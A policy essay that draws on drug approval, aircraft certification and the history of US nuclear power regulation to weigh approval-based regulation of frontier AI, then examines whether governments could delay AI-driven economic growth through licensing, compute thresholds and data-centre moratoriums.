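The central rule in proposals for approval regulation of frontier models, proof of safety before sale, comes from medicine regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, drew lessons for AI from the FDA in 2023. *Certified Safe* starts from the drug disaster of 1937, but bases most of its plan on how American regulators certify aircraft.

Under that plan, a developer would need authorisation before training any model above a computing threshold, much as a drug company needs permission before testing on people. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on requirements and an experiment to check each one. The developer would then run the experiments. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could deploy it and which safety measures had to continue afterwards.

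Writing that list would be much harder for AI than for a drug. A drug company claims that its product treats a particular disease, and a trial can test that claim. But people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, many of which its developer never thought of. Trials are also bad at finding rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has about a one-in-four chance of including at least one case. An AI catastrophe might be rarer still, and regulators could not wait for the first case as they do with side effects.

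A developer can use an unapproved model for its own research, whereas an unapproved drug harms nobody while it sits in the manufacturer's warehouse. *Certified Safe* lists such unauthorised use among the main difficulties, which is one reason the plan starts before training. If developers produce a new generation every six months, a ten-month review, which is normal for a drug, would also keep a frontier model off the market until after its successor was ready.

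The record on medicines and devices also suggests ways to make approval less burdensome. A regulator could publish its evidence requirements early, since Stern found that guidelines shortened reviews. It could also hire enough staff to meet deadlines and help small developers with their first application. Legislators could require it to relax the rules for types of AI model that had proved safe in use. Otherwise the rules may last much longer than the reasons for them, as when the FDA took nearly ten years to move soft contact lenses to a lower regulatory class.

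## Did safety regulation stop the growth of nuclear power?

Safety rules made American nuclear plants much more expensive, but they were not the only reason the industry stopped growing. Utilities began to postpone and cancel reactors in large numbers in 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity had slowed and they were struggling to raise money. The rules did the most damage when they changed during construction. France and South Korea also had safety regulators, but apparently built more cheaply by repeating a few designs for a single customer.

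### The collapse in orders

In the early and mid-1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold American utilities complete reactors at a fixed price and lost a lot of money on them. According to *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, utilities were ordering more than 30 reactors a year by 1967. Orders dipped at the end of the decade and returned to that level between 1972 and 1974. In 1975 and 1976, utilities cancelled more reactors than they ordered.

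The change came in late 1974, when utilities postponed about half of their nuclear projects, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. They placed no orders after 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973 (Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, 1998).

The American nuclear industry was already shrinking when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, point out that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before the accident. The accident probably caused some of the later cancellations, but many of those projects had the same problems as the ones utilities had already abandoned.

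Costs had also been rising for years. The figures below, in 1982 dollars and excluding interest, come from *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

| Measure | Earlier plants | Later plants |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost per kilowatt | $430 (finished 1971) | $1,880 (due 1983–87) |
| Manual labour per kilowatt | 3.5 hours (started 1967) | 21.6 hours (due 1982–85) |
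| Engineering and field services per kilowatt | 1.3 hours (1967) | 9.2 hours (1980) |
| Electric cable per megawatt | 2,000 feet (1971) | 5,000 feet (due 1982–85) |
| Time from permit to operation | 60 months (permit 1966) | 120 months (permits 1971–74) |

Plants finished in 1978 cost $1,020 per kilowatt, more than twice as much as those finished in 1971, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 can't explain that increase. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) found that costs in seven countries fell quickly until the late 1960s and 1970s, then began to rise quickly.

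### How the rules raised costs

The Atomic Energy Commission regulated American reactors until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. Between 1971 and 1978 the number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 to 143, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Many dealt with real dangers. Designers had ignored earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault, and underestimated how much of the country was at risk from tornadoes.

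A new rule costs little if regulators issue it before construction starts. But when the NRC issued a construction permit in the 1970s, engineers had typically designed only 30 to 35 per cent of the reactor. They designed the rest during construction, while the rules kept changing. A crew might install a pipe, take it out to meet a new earthquake rule, and then find that the stronger supports blocked another crew's cables. The NRC could also order changes to finished reactors, known as backfitting, if the changes brought "substantial additional protection".

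Construction workers at nuclear sites lost most of their time to delays and rework. In a 1980 survey, they reported losing 11 hours a week waiting for tools and materials, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 hours redoing work.

Yandle treated exemptions for existing producers as a warning sign of rent-seeking. Backfitting rules do nearly the opposite, because they impose new costs on companies that have already built plants. The rules are therefore hard to see as an attempt by the nuclear industry to protect itself.

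Quality control added paperwork to almost every part. Around 1975 the NRC stopped accepting ordinary structural steel supports in nuclear plants. The replacements cost two to three times as much for steel of the same quality, and the checking procedures accounted for virtually all of the difference. At Diablo Canyon in California, if one part blocked another, the crew had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing. This happened thousands of times. Many manufacturers decided that certification wasn't worth the trouble, so those that did certify their parts faced less competition and could charge more, earning a rent from a rule that nobody had designed for their benefit.

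A court added another requirement in 1971. Local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland argued that the Atomic Energy Commission had not done the environmental review that a new federal law required, and the court agreed. The commission then had to weigh the costs and benefits of every proposed plant against alternatives that used other fuels or sites. Licensing almost stopped while the commission rewrote its procedures.

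Regulators also require plants to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). A plant that stays below the legal limit must still reduce doses further wherever the benefit justifies the cost. This requirement is based on the assumption that even tiny doses cause some cancers, in proportion to the dose. In 1975 the NRC decided that equipment to reduce radioactive releases was worth installing if it cost less than $1,000 per person-rem avoided. (A person-rem is one rem of radiation to one person, or a hundredth of a rem to each of 100 people.) Suppose a filter costs $500,000 and spares 10,000 neighbours a hundredth of a rem each. It avoids 100 person-rem at $5,000 per person-rem, so the plant doesn't have to install it.

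Critics say ALARA prevents nuclear power from ever becoming cheap, because whenever costs fall, regulators can call more protection reasonable. The $1,000 figure guards against this for radioactive releases. But Ehrlich described the NRC's general standard for nuclear plants as "as safe as practicable", which sets no dollar limit on extra safety, so the critics' argument is stronger there.

### Breaking down the increase

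Most products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Economists often describe this with the formula

*C* = *ax*^(−*b*),

where *C* is the cost of one unit, *x* is the total amount built so far, and *a* and *b* are constants. Each time *x* doubles, the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*), called the learning rate. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, estimated it for 107 American nuclear plants at minus 115 per cent. Every time total capacity doubled, the cost of a plant was therefore multiplied by 2.15. Costs rose even among plants with the same standard reactor, and in three out of four such designs the first plant was the cheapest.

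Eash-Gates and colleagues then divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase in cost. The reactor design had not changed. The government database behind these figures listed possible reasons, including new safety rules, rework, preoccupation with inspections, and low worker morale, but not how much each contributed.

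To measure what caused costs to rise, Eash-Gates and colleagues looked closely at one component, the containment building. This is the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive gas from escaping in an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

| Cause | Share of the increase in containment cost |
|---|---|
| Safety staff and inspectors interrupting work on site | about 30% |
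| Other declines in site productivity | about 40% |
| Research and redesign | about 30% |

Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40 per cent, and the amount of concrete by half. Productivity fell five to six times faster than in the construction industry as a whole, with a sharp drop just after Three Mile Island. Most of the later increase in cost came from a new design that cools itself without an operator's help and needs a steel shell five times as thick.

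The 30 per cent figure for safety interruptions applies to the containment, but it is often misquoted. The Institute for Progress applies it to the cost of whole plants, although the containment's direct costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. Even for the containment, the figure is closer to a minimum for the effect of safety concerns, because safety was also one of the aims of the redesign and constantly changing rules probably contributed to the low morale. The division between causes also depended on engineering judgement, because several causes slowed the same workers at once.

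A 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress produced a much higher estimate. It found that rules introduced between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s had increased the cost of a plant by 176 per cent. The study covers an earlier period, when the number of rules was growing fastest, so it doesn't contradict the lower figure. Together, the two estimates suggest that regulation caused a large part of the increase in costs, and perhaps most of it before 1979.

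Ehrlich's results for delays point the other way. He compared the dates when utilities and regulators expected to finish each stage with the actual dates, and concluded that changes to the regulatory process could not have prevented about two-thirds of the delay. The longest delays came from weak demand and trouble raising money, which together held up the average project by more than a year. Safety and environmental questions typically added about six months, and public participation another six. But this method misses any delay that a utility expected. If a utility knew that the rules would add three years and planned for them, Ehrlich would not have counted those years as delay.

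### Demand, interest and management

American demand for electricity grew by 7.1 per cent a year from 1960 to 1972, fast enough to double every ten years, but by only 2.6 per cent a year from 1973 to 1982. A utility that had ten large power stations in 1973 and planned for the old rate would have expected to need almost 20 by 1983, but it would have needed only 13. Cancelling most of the planned stations made sense regardless of what they would have cost.

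Utilities also ran short of money. At the start of the 1970s almost 80 per cent of them had one of the two highest credit ratings, but by 1981 fewer than a quarter did. Inflation increased their costs, and the state commissions that set electricity prices were slow to let them charge more. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors, listed five main reasons why utilities were cancelling and delaying power stations, including slower growth in demand, difficulty with financing, and a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system.

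High interest rates made long projects more expensive, but construction costs had more than quadrupled even without interest. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that, with inflation at 7 per cent and interest at 12 per cent, financing and rising component prices would add 30 per cent to the real cost of a plant that took eight years to build and 48 per cent to one that took twelve. The extra four years would therefore raise the total cost by about 14 per cent.

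Coal plants are a useful comparison because the same utilities built them for the same customers and borrowed in the same markets. Between 1971 and the 1980s the real cost of a coal plant roughly tripled, partly because of rules on air pollution, while the cost of a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold. The time needed to build a coal plant hardly changed, from 58 months to about 60. From 1972 to 1983 utilities cancelled more than twice as many nuclear units as coal units. So weak demand and expensive borrowing explain why utilities wanted fewer power stations of any kind, while the extra cost and delay of nuclear plants explain why they cancelled more nuclear units than coal units.

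Regulation doesn't explain all of that extra cost either. Among plants due in the mid-1980s, Duke Power's McGuire station cost $840 per kilowatt and Long Island Lighting's Shoreham about $3,500, although both had the same federal regulator. Experience explains some of the gap, because a utility's next nuclear plant cost 8 to 10 per cent less for each site where it had already built one. But dozens of American utilities built reactors, with several manufacturers and engineering firms, and many built only one or two. Their plants often differed in almost everything except the reactor.

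### France and South Korea

France bought its reactors through one state-owned utility, Électricité de France, and built long series of nearly identical plants. Pielke compares the French and American records in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* American plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. The main French series of the late 1970s and early 1980s typically took 65 to 90 months, and costs rose only modestly over the series.

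The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus of the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those built in the world. The United States was an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in many of the other countries and fell continuously in South Korea. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, campaigns for nuclear power.

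Koomey and colleagues rejected this conclusion. They had two main objections:

- The study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest as if workers had built the plant in a single night. This hides much of the damage when construction takes twelve years instead of six.
- Some of the data were unreliable. The French total of €73 billion left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and other costs. With those and the interest that the utility reported, the total was €106 billion. The South Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility, and no independent auditor had checked them.

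South Korea was the only country in the study where costs had clearly fallen in recent decades. In almost all the others, costs had risen since the 1970s.

The criticism weakens the claim that nuclear power has no tendency to become more expensive. It does much less to weaken the claim that America did unusually badly, because the correction raises the French total by 45 per cent, while American costs quadrupled in about fifteen years. The difference in construction times also doesn't depend on cost figures.

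It is harder to say why France did better. Repeating one design helped, but France also gave opponents fewer chances to go to court, and its regulator worked closely with the one utility it supervised. A design can only stay the same if the rules stay fairly stable, so the effects of standardisation and regulation are hard to separate. France has since lost much of its advantage. Its newest reactor, at Flamanville, joined the grid in December 2024, twelve years late and at about four times its original budget. Requirements changed while manufacturers were making large components, which added years to the work.

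South Korea's single utility designs, builds and runs all its plants, so it can use what it learned on one project in the next. But it also relies on quality paperwork to confirm that parts are safe, and in 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts. The government shut several reactors while workers replaced the parts.

### Accidents and the coal and oil industries

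The Three Mile Island accident led to changes in safety rules, even though it released little radiation and studies have found no clear effect on the health of people living nearby. The safety changes that followed added an estimated 10 per cent to the labour cost of a new plant and 15 per cent to the material cost. Public attitudes may also have affected costs before any accident. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics. Nuclear plants may have faced more lawsuits and stricter state reviews there, though those states may also have had higher wages.

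Chernobyl was a far worse accident. In April 1986 a Soviet reactor exploded and burned for over a week, and the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. In Finland the share of people with a positive view of nuclear power fell from 35 to 22 per cent.

In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) used American campaign donations from 1979 to 2014 to study whether companies and unions that competed with nuclear power took advantage of this fear. After Chernobyl, fossil-fuel companies became about four percentage points more likely to donate to politicians, compared with other firms. The amount each donor gave didn't clearly rise until after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

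After Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more fossil-fuel money also voted against nuclear power more often, especially in close votes. They had not done so before the accident. The comparison follows the same members over time, so companies' support for politicians who had always opposed nuclear power can't fully explain the result. But companies could have given more to members who were turning against nuclear power for other reasons.

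Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising before the accident published more articles against nuclear power after it. The companies had not bought extra advertisements, so editors may have been reluctant to annoy a good customer.

In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. After Chernobyl, these members each gave about 1.5 more anti-nuclear speeches a year than other members. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such increase, so a general concern for workers' safety is an unlikely explanation. But Labour was in opposition until 1997 and couldn't have stopped a reactor. The British programme ran into trouble mainly when the government tried to sell the electricity industry in 1989 and found that investors wouldn't buy the nuclear plants.

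This history fits Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" pattern well. Environmental groups campaigned sincerely against nuclear power, and coal and oil interests gained from the result. Sometimes the two were directly connected. In 1970 the head of the Atlantic Richfield oil company gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth, which strongly opposed nuclear power.

There is good evidence that fossil-fuel interests tried to hold back nuclear power, but much weaker evidence that they succeeded. Makarin and colleagues estimate that Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer nuclear plants, and that the resulting air pollution took 318 million years of life, including 141 million in the United States. They warn readers not to take these numbers literally. The American estimate assumes that the number of operating reactors would have kept growing as it had before 1986, but the reactors that opened in the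 early 1980s were ones that utilities had ordered by 1973. Orders fell more than a decade before Chernobyl, so growth was going to stop once utilities finished those reactors, though the accident may have prevented a recovery.

Outside America the timing fits better. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that the slowdown in democracies was stronger where fossil-fuel reserves were large. We would expect this if coal and oil producers had influenced the slowdown, but a country with cheap coal also needs reactors less.

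### The harm that rules may have prevented

Since Three Mile Island, American reactors have run for a combined total of more than 4,000 years without another meltdown. If each reactor had had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown each year, we would expect about four by now, and the probability of having none would be about 2 per cent. The true risk was therefore probably lower. New rules and the industry itself both deserve some of the credit. After the accident, the industry set up its own inspection body because it feared that another accident would ruin every company in it.

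Strict rules were easier to defend in the 1970s, when regulators knew much less about the risk of accidents than they do after decades of experience. The NRC had relied on a 1975 study of the chances of a serious accident, but it withdrew its support for that study in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island. Ehrlich thought it was unclear whether to relax the standards before the uncertainty was resolved.

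Whether nuclear safety rules are worth their cost depends on numbers that nobody knows well. As a rough calculation, suppose the rules reduce a reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and one meltdown in ten is as bad as Fukushima, which the Japanese government expected to cost about $200 billion. The rules are then worth about $18 million a year for each reactor, or $36 million for a plant with two. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that regulation costs the average American plant around $60 million a year, which is more than the rules are worth on these assumptions. But if one meltdown in five were that bad, the rules would be worth $72 million a year to the two-reactor plant, more than they cost.

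This leaves out the plants that utilities never built. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl, so a rule that prevents one meltdown but leads utilities to burn coal for decades can cause more deaths than it prevents. Stopping construction can also make the remaining reactors more dangerous, because older reactors have more accidents and designers estimate that the newest types are much less likely to melt down. Makarin and colleagues found that after 1986 the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years compared with other countries.

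Germany's nuclear phase-out is the clearest case of a safety policy that probably did more harm than good. After Fukushima, the government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors within months and scheduled the rest to close. The last three shut in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures after Fukushima cost Germany €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or roughly €36 to €96 per resident, largely because of air pollution from power stations burning more fossil fuel.

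Five reactors melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one for every 4,000. At that rate, eight German reactors would have had one meltdown in 500 years. For the closures to be worth €3 billion a year, that meltdown would have had to cost €1.5 trillion, several times as much as Fukushima. For them to be worth €8 billion a year, it would have had to cost €4 trillion. The closures therefore look like a poor bargain, although an accident near a German city could be exceptionally expensive and some voters would pay a lot to be free of the worry.

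Other European governments have drawn similar conclusions. Nuclear power supplied about a third of Europe's electricity in 1990 and now supplies about 15 per cent. Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026) reports that the European Commission now considers nuclear power part of clean energy, and that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, has called turning away from it a strategic mistake.

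### American reforms since 2024

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with large majorities from both parties. The act required the NRC to change its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. It also reduced the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews, and set a deadline of about two years for decisions on some new reactors at existing nuclear sites. The NRC adopted its new mission statement in January 2025.

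President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power that May. They called for 300 gigawatts of new plants by 2050, according to Straight Arrow News' *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*. That is about three times the capacity of all the reactors now running in the US. One order required the NRC to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months and to reconsider ALARA and the assumption that tiny doses of radiation cause cancer. It also gave the NRC until November 2026 to completely rewrite its rules.

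The NRC has since worked faster. In December 2025 it completed its safety review of a new type of reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled. But Trump had dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners that June, and critics fear that the agency is losing its independence. If Carpenter is right that approval creates trust, a loss of independence could hurt the industry, because people are more likely to accept a reactor nearby if they believe somebody independent has checked it.

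Faster licensing will probably reduce costs by less than its supporters hope. Ehrlich estimated that a similar reform bill from 1978 would make a plant about 9 per cent cheaper. More recently, the NRC used a streamlined procedure meant to prevent the delays of the 1970s for the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, approving their construction and operation together in 2012. They still opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than $30 billion, compared with a first estimate of $14 billion. Workers there placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed.

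A late change in requirements again contributed to the trouble at Vogtle. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse had applied for approval of the reactor, the NRC made it redesign the outer building to withstand an aircraft crash. A promise not to change the rules for a design once construction has begun might save more than a shorter review would. The NRC would need an exception for serious dangers it discovered later, but the promise would be worthless unless that exception was narrow.

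Utilities could give up nuclear power in the 1970s because they could generate electricity from coal instead. AI's customers may not have a similar substitute. Demand for electricity is now growing again, partly because of AI. The accident at Three Mile Island left the plant's second reactor undamaged. The owner closed that reactor in 2019 because it was losing money, but agreed in 2024 to restart it and sell the electricity to Microsoft for its data centres.

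## Could governments hold back a technology this valuable?

Governments can probably delay AI's effects on the economy by years, and perhaps by decades. Preventing them for good would require rival states to cooperate for longer than they usually do. Limits on training weaken over time because a model of any given ability gets cheaper to train each year, but rules that reserve work for people can last. In America, some of the most effective resistance so far has come from residents opposing nearby data centres.

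### Why the gains could be so large

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined whether AI able to replace people in most or all jobs could produce explosive growth. They define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30 per cent above its previous peak within a year. Both worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and later helped found a company that aims to automate work.

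If an economy doubles its workers and machines, it can double its output by building a copy of every factory. It also has twice as many researchers, and everybody can use what they discover, so output more than doubles. Human populations grow too slowly for this to have a dramatic effect, but AI workers are programs running on chips, so an economy could spend its extra output on more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the hardware and electricity for one AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, if it needed as much computing as a human brain. Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, and if it were ten times what they assumed, explosive growth would be unlikely at those prices.

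They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, debated the same question in June 2023. They defined explosive growth slightly more loosely, as growth ten times faster than in the past century, or about 20 per cent a year, for at least a decade. Assuming that AI can do nearly everything people do, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 per cent chance and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 per cent.

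### The argument that rules only delay

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could slow AI. Governments could restrict the largest training runs, require human supervision when AI does certain work, or use copyright law to keep data from developers. Training needs buildings full of chips, which regulators can find, and a frightening accident might push governments to act. They still think regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

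A country that banned AI might give up several times its current income, far more than any country has lost by restricting an earlier technology. A government will also be reluctant to hold back if it expects AI to give its rivals a military advantage. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

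Arms control is a more hopeful comparison than some suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. An agreement on AI that worked as imperfectly as nuclear arms control could still keep the most dangerous systems out of most countries for decades. But the comparison is limited because AI, unlike a bomb, earns its owner money.

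The falling cost of training is a more serious problem for regulators. In the debate, Besiroglu said it falls by roughly 60 per cent a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $100,000 in ten years, so a government enforcing a limit would have to monitor a huge number of small buyers.

A threshold based on computing would start to lose its effect much sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates from image recognition, in which better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result every nine or 16 months. If language models improve at the same rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would fall below California's threshold of 10^26 in two and a half to four and a half years. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more firms. A limit would still hold back the best models, because developers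 would get better results if they could legally use more computing.

Erdil and Besiroglu cite the example of Britain, which tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Samuel Slater, who had learned how Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines worked, sailed to America in 1789. He had a mill running in Rhode Island the next year, about two decades after Arkwright opened his own.

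Britain, however, used the machines itself and tried only to keep them from other countries, so its failure is evidence about export controls. Railways are a better test of whether a state can refuse a technology. The Russian and Chinese empires both held them back at home for decades. Russia began to build quickly after losing the Crimean War in 1856, and China after losing to Japan in 1895. Military defeat ended the refusal in both cases, much as Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about competition would predict.

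### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy thinks AI will speed up growth but expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to keep that growth from becoming explosive. Some are physical. Crops take time to grow, diseases take time to progress, and robots may have to learn some jobs as slowly as apprentices do. Others come from people's preference for human teachers and performers. Many are legal, such as planning permission, drug trials and professional licences. Clancy believes these bottlenecks would prevent explosive growth only in combination.

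Suppose a new AI service has to get past ten separate obstacles, and has a 90 per cent chance of clearing each one within a year. Its chance of clearing all ten in that year is 35 per cent. With 20 obstacles, it is 12 per cent. The service can therefore be delayed even if no single profession or agency has much power, and removing one obstacle hardly helps.

Clancy also describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which inventing something requires people or machines to complete every task on a long list. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, invention goes only twice as fast. If machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks each year while inventing gets 1 per cent harder, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at about 2 per cent a year. Clancy thinks this fits the twentieth century, when machines replaced a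 lot of human work and growth hardly changed.

Besiroglu replied that earlier machines automated small parts of production and required expensive changes around them, whereas advanced AI could take over many tasks at once. He also expected that investors would concentrate on whichever task was holding up the rest, and that the profits would create pressure to remove legal obstacles. Clancy answered that such incentives had existed throughout the twentieth century. He added that the argument about political pressure assumes AI is already very powerful. If other obstacles keep the early gains small, fewer people will have a reason to fight the rules.

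In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products and people's adoption of them. They expect adoption to take decades because it depends on how quickly people and organisations can change. In one of their examples, factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and it took about 40 years for most to reorganise their buildings and working practices to suit electric power. If AI is similar, its effects would arrive slowly even without regulation.

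Companies are buying AI much faster than they bought electric motors, as Anthropic's growth in 2026 shows. But AI sales don't measure how far customers have reorganised their work, and that reorganisation is the slow step in Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

### If the law keeps some work human

Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for an economy in which AI does most tasks but not all. It assumes that tasks complement each other, as design and construction do: better designs are worth little if nobody can build them. Output is

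*Y* = *A* × (average of *I*^*ρ* over all tasks)^(1/*ρ*),

where *I* is the labour and equipment that go into a task and *A* is general productivity. The number *ρ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is negative when tasks complement each other, and the further below zero it is, the more a neglected task holds back the rest.

At first the economy divides its resources evenly, so output is *AI*. Then AI provides unlimited input to most tasks, but the law reserves a fraction *f* for people. Because *ρ* is negative, *I*^*ρ* falls to zero for the automated tasks and they no longer limit output. The original resources all move to the reserved tasks, which each get *I*/*f*. Output rises by the factor

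*f*^((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*).

If *ρ* is −1, this is 1/*f*², so output rises 100-fold if the law reserves 10 per cent of tasks and 16-fold if it reserves 25 per cent. The economy then works like a job whose tasks must be done one after another. Automating nine-tenths of the tasks cuts the time to a tenth, and moving all the workers to the remaining tasks makes those go ten times faster, so the whole job goes 100 times faster.

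| Share of tasks reserved | *ρ* = −0.5 | *ρ* = −1 | *ρ* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000-fold | 100-fold | 32-fold |
| 25% | 64-fold | 16-fold | 8-fold |
| 50% | 8-fold | 4-fold | 2.8-fold |

Estimates of how easily machines replace labour in the United States imply a *ρ* between about −1.2 and −0.14, but tasks may be harder to substitute for one another than machines are for workers.

Unlimited input is also a strong assumption. With *f* at 10 per cent and *ρ* at −1, output rises 53-fold if AI provides 100 times the original input to each automated task, but only tenfold if it provides ten times. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million AI workers.

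The formula also assumes that displaced workers can move into the reserved jobs. If none could, the gain would fall from 100-fold to tenfold, or from 16-fold to fourfold. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model of how AI could affect the economy, lets users compare these two extremes. A law that reserves medicine for human doctors also makes it hard for a displaced accountant to move into medicine, because training a doctor takes about a decade.

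Nobody knows how large *f* would be. More than 20 per cent of American workers are in licensed occupations, and a law that reserved all their work would still allow output to rise 25-fold if *ρ* is −1. Most licensing laws reserve only part of an occupation's work.

The time this takes matters more for explosive growth than the final level of output. The table gives the average yearly growth if the rise is spread evenly.

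| Years taken | 16-fold rise | 100-fold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 58% |
| 20 | 15% | 26% |
| 50 | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 4.7% |

Only the ten-year cases meet the 30 per cent definition of explosive growth, though a 100-fold rise over 20 years would still meet the looser definition in the debate. Rules that stretched automation over 50 years would therefore prevent explosive growth even if they all eventually disappeared. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays are possible, so they disagree with Clancy less than their probabilities suggest.

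Delay could also end suddenly. If *ρ* is −1 and legislators cut the reserved share from 25 to 10 per cent, output eventually rises more than sixfold. Before the cut, the people doing the reserved work would earn most of the economy's income, because the automated tasks would cost almost nothing. Those workers would have an enormous rent to defend, which would give everyone else a strong reason to end it.

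### Technologies that governments did hold back

Governments have restricted several promising technologies for decades. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Concorde, which cut the journey from London to New York from about seven hours to three and a half, could fly at full speed only over the sea. Airlines flew 14 of them and retired the last in 2003. Concorde also burned a lot of fuel, so it might have failed even without the ban. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban.

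The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998 and resumed only in 2004. European farmers still grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim's 2014 review of 147 studies found that genetically modified crops had raised yields by 22 per cent on average, with larger gains in poorer countries.

Governments have gone furthest in restricting the editing of human embryos' genes in ways that children would inherit. Dozens of countries forbid it, though no treaty binds the whole world. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

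Countries lost little by giving up these three technologies. If 20 million passengers a year each saved four hours by flying supersonic, and valued an hour at $100, the gain would be $8 billion, or about 0.03 per cent of America's national income. Farming makes up less than 2 per cent of the EU's economy, so even a 22 per cent rise in all farm output would add less than half a per cent to the economy. Parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually avoid doing so by screening embryos, so editing would currently help few of them.

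These cases therefore don't show that governments could refuse something that multiplied national income. They fit the earlier finding that lobbying delays modest improvements much more than great leaps. But legislators usually vote on particular uses of AI, such as giving legal advice or reading a scan, rather than on AI as a whole, and each use is worth perhaps 1 per cent of national income or less. The best reason to take Clancy's bottlenecks seriously is that a country could reject hundreds of these uses, losing little each time, without ever deciding to give up explosive growth.

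### Opposition to data centres

Maine's legislature approved a statewide pause on large data centres in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose one. New York's pause covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts of power (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026) and can last up to a year while the state writes new rules (ABC11, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). A stricter bill was on its way to Hochul in early December (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026).

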